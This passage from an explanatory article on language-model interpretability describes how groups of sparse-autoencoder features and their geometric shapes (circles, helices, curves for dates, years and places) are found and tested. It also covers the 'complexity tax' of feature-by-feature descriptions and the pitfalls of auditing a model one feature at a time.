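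The researchers compared five ways of measuring the link between directions, using the top three features for each of colour, weekday and temperature. The Ising couplings, and the simpler probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. This is a small test, with only nine features, which were chosen using labels.

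They then ran the method on a whole SAE without labels. It found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one they hadn't looked for, which seems to track how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They present this group as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses.

Features can also fire together because they belong to the same topic. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) finds many such groups by linking features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one fires tells you about the other. Keeping the strongest 1% of links gave 814 groups of at least four features. The paper uses these groups to describe training data, and its method doesn't require them to form curves.

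The Ising model removes indirect links, such as those between two features that both fire with a third, but it keeps direct links between words that people use together. The check on principal components doesn't rule out false curves either, since even a random walk has most of its variance in a few components. The months in Prieto and colleagues' compression network formed a circle only because of which words occur together. Showing that the model uses a group found this way as a quantity still requires labels and an intervention.

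### Testing shapes against labels

Once researchers have labels, they can test which shape fits. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) automates this test. The user supplies a list of candidate shapes, so the method can't find a shape that isn't on the list.

Each shape specifies how far apart two labelled values should be. For dates on a circle of radius 1, the distance is 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the time between the dates, going the shorter way round the calendar, as a fraction of a year. The method finds a linear map into three dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. It then measures the remaining mismatch, called stress, on examples it didn't use for fitting.

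Tiblias and colleagues tested how well seven shapes fitted data from prompts about three people and the times of their actions, mostly with models of two to three billion parameters. Dates fitted a circle best in most models when the question was who came first. When the question was who was born in spring, the same dates formed separate clusters by the end of the prompt. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, but the researchers warn that this may be an artefact of the logarithmic spacing they used for the durations. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted slightly better than a flat map.

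To exclude false curves, the researchers repeated the fits on different splits of the data and accepted a shape only if it fit better than every other shape by a statistically significant margin. As a control, they randomised the labels, which lowered the fit score, −log(stress), from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5 on questions about durations. They also added noise to Llama-3.2-3B's activations. Noise in as few as two of the directions they had found reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of up to about 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

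Holding out whole dates, as Kadlčík and colleagues did with numbers, would be a stricter test than using new sentences, because the same date can appear in both the fitting and the test sentences. It would show whether the curve predicts where a new date belongs. Several shapes often fitted almost equally well, which is expected because a linear map can extract either a line or a circle from a helix. The best-fitting shape is therefore the one that a linear map can extract most cleanly, and the full representation may contain others.

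The method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* needs labels but doesn't need a list of possible shapes in advance. It ranks smooth functions of the label by how well a linear map predicts them, with each function uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and stops when R² on held-out examples stays below zero.

The paper applied this to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The first five functions roughly separated the decades. For places in the United States, the first 32 separated many of the states. Some functions were easier to predict than the year or location itself, so a value probe for the year would have missed some of the most precisely stored information. Steering along the curve for years also changed the release dates the model gave.

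### The complexity tax

A tiled curve can be described correctly either by listing the features and how strongly each is active or by giving a position on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the list of features is often needlessly complicated because it breaks the model into many small pieces with many interactions between them. They call the extra work this creates a "complexity tax".

Haiku's boundary heads show how much complexity a feature-by-feature description can add. Ten features cover the character count. If ten also cover the line width, describing how one head compares the two quantities takes up to 100 pairwise interactions, and describing three heads takes up to 300. The geometric description needs only one rotation per head. It also explains why the same distance from the end of the line triggers a head at every width, which looks like a coincidence in the list of interactions.

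The geometric description takes more of the researchers' time than the feature description. Gurnee and colleagues say it is straightforward for known continuous variables but becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to express as numbers. They also needed the features to find out which quantities to study, after a first attempt without features made little progress. Features are therefore a good way to find a quantity, and the extra effort of describing its curve is worthwhile when several parts of the model use that quantity.

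### Reading one feature at a time

Suppose an auditor reads an SAE's features one by one to find out whether a model tracks a person's age. One feature might fire for people in their thirties and another for people in their fifties, so each looks like a detector for a group of people. Neither feature alone shows that the model orders ages, how precisely it stores them, or that other features cover the ages in between.

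Switching off single features can be misleading too. On the circle with eight directions, each is active over a quarter of the values, so removing one changes nothing for the other three quarters. Under dilution, several features cover the same range of values, and removing one may have little effect even there. The auditor could test every feature this way and conclude that none matters much, although the model depends on the quantity they represent together. Steering with one feature has a similar problem, because it pushes the activation in a fixed direction while the curve bends away.

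Some quantities don't even have a recognisable set of SAE features. Bassi and Tomar found that SAE features for Gemma-2-2B divide up bracket depth (how many brackets are open at that point in the text) quite cleanly. One feature fires only at depth zero, another rises steadily with depth, and others peak at particular depths. But for the size of a number, the features' activity was erratic and formed no orderly family, even though linear probes could read number size from the same model with high accuracy. An auditor who relied on the SAE alone could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent the size of numbers.
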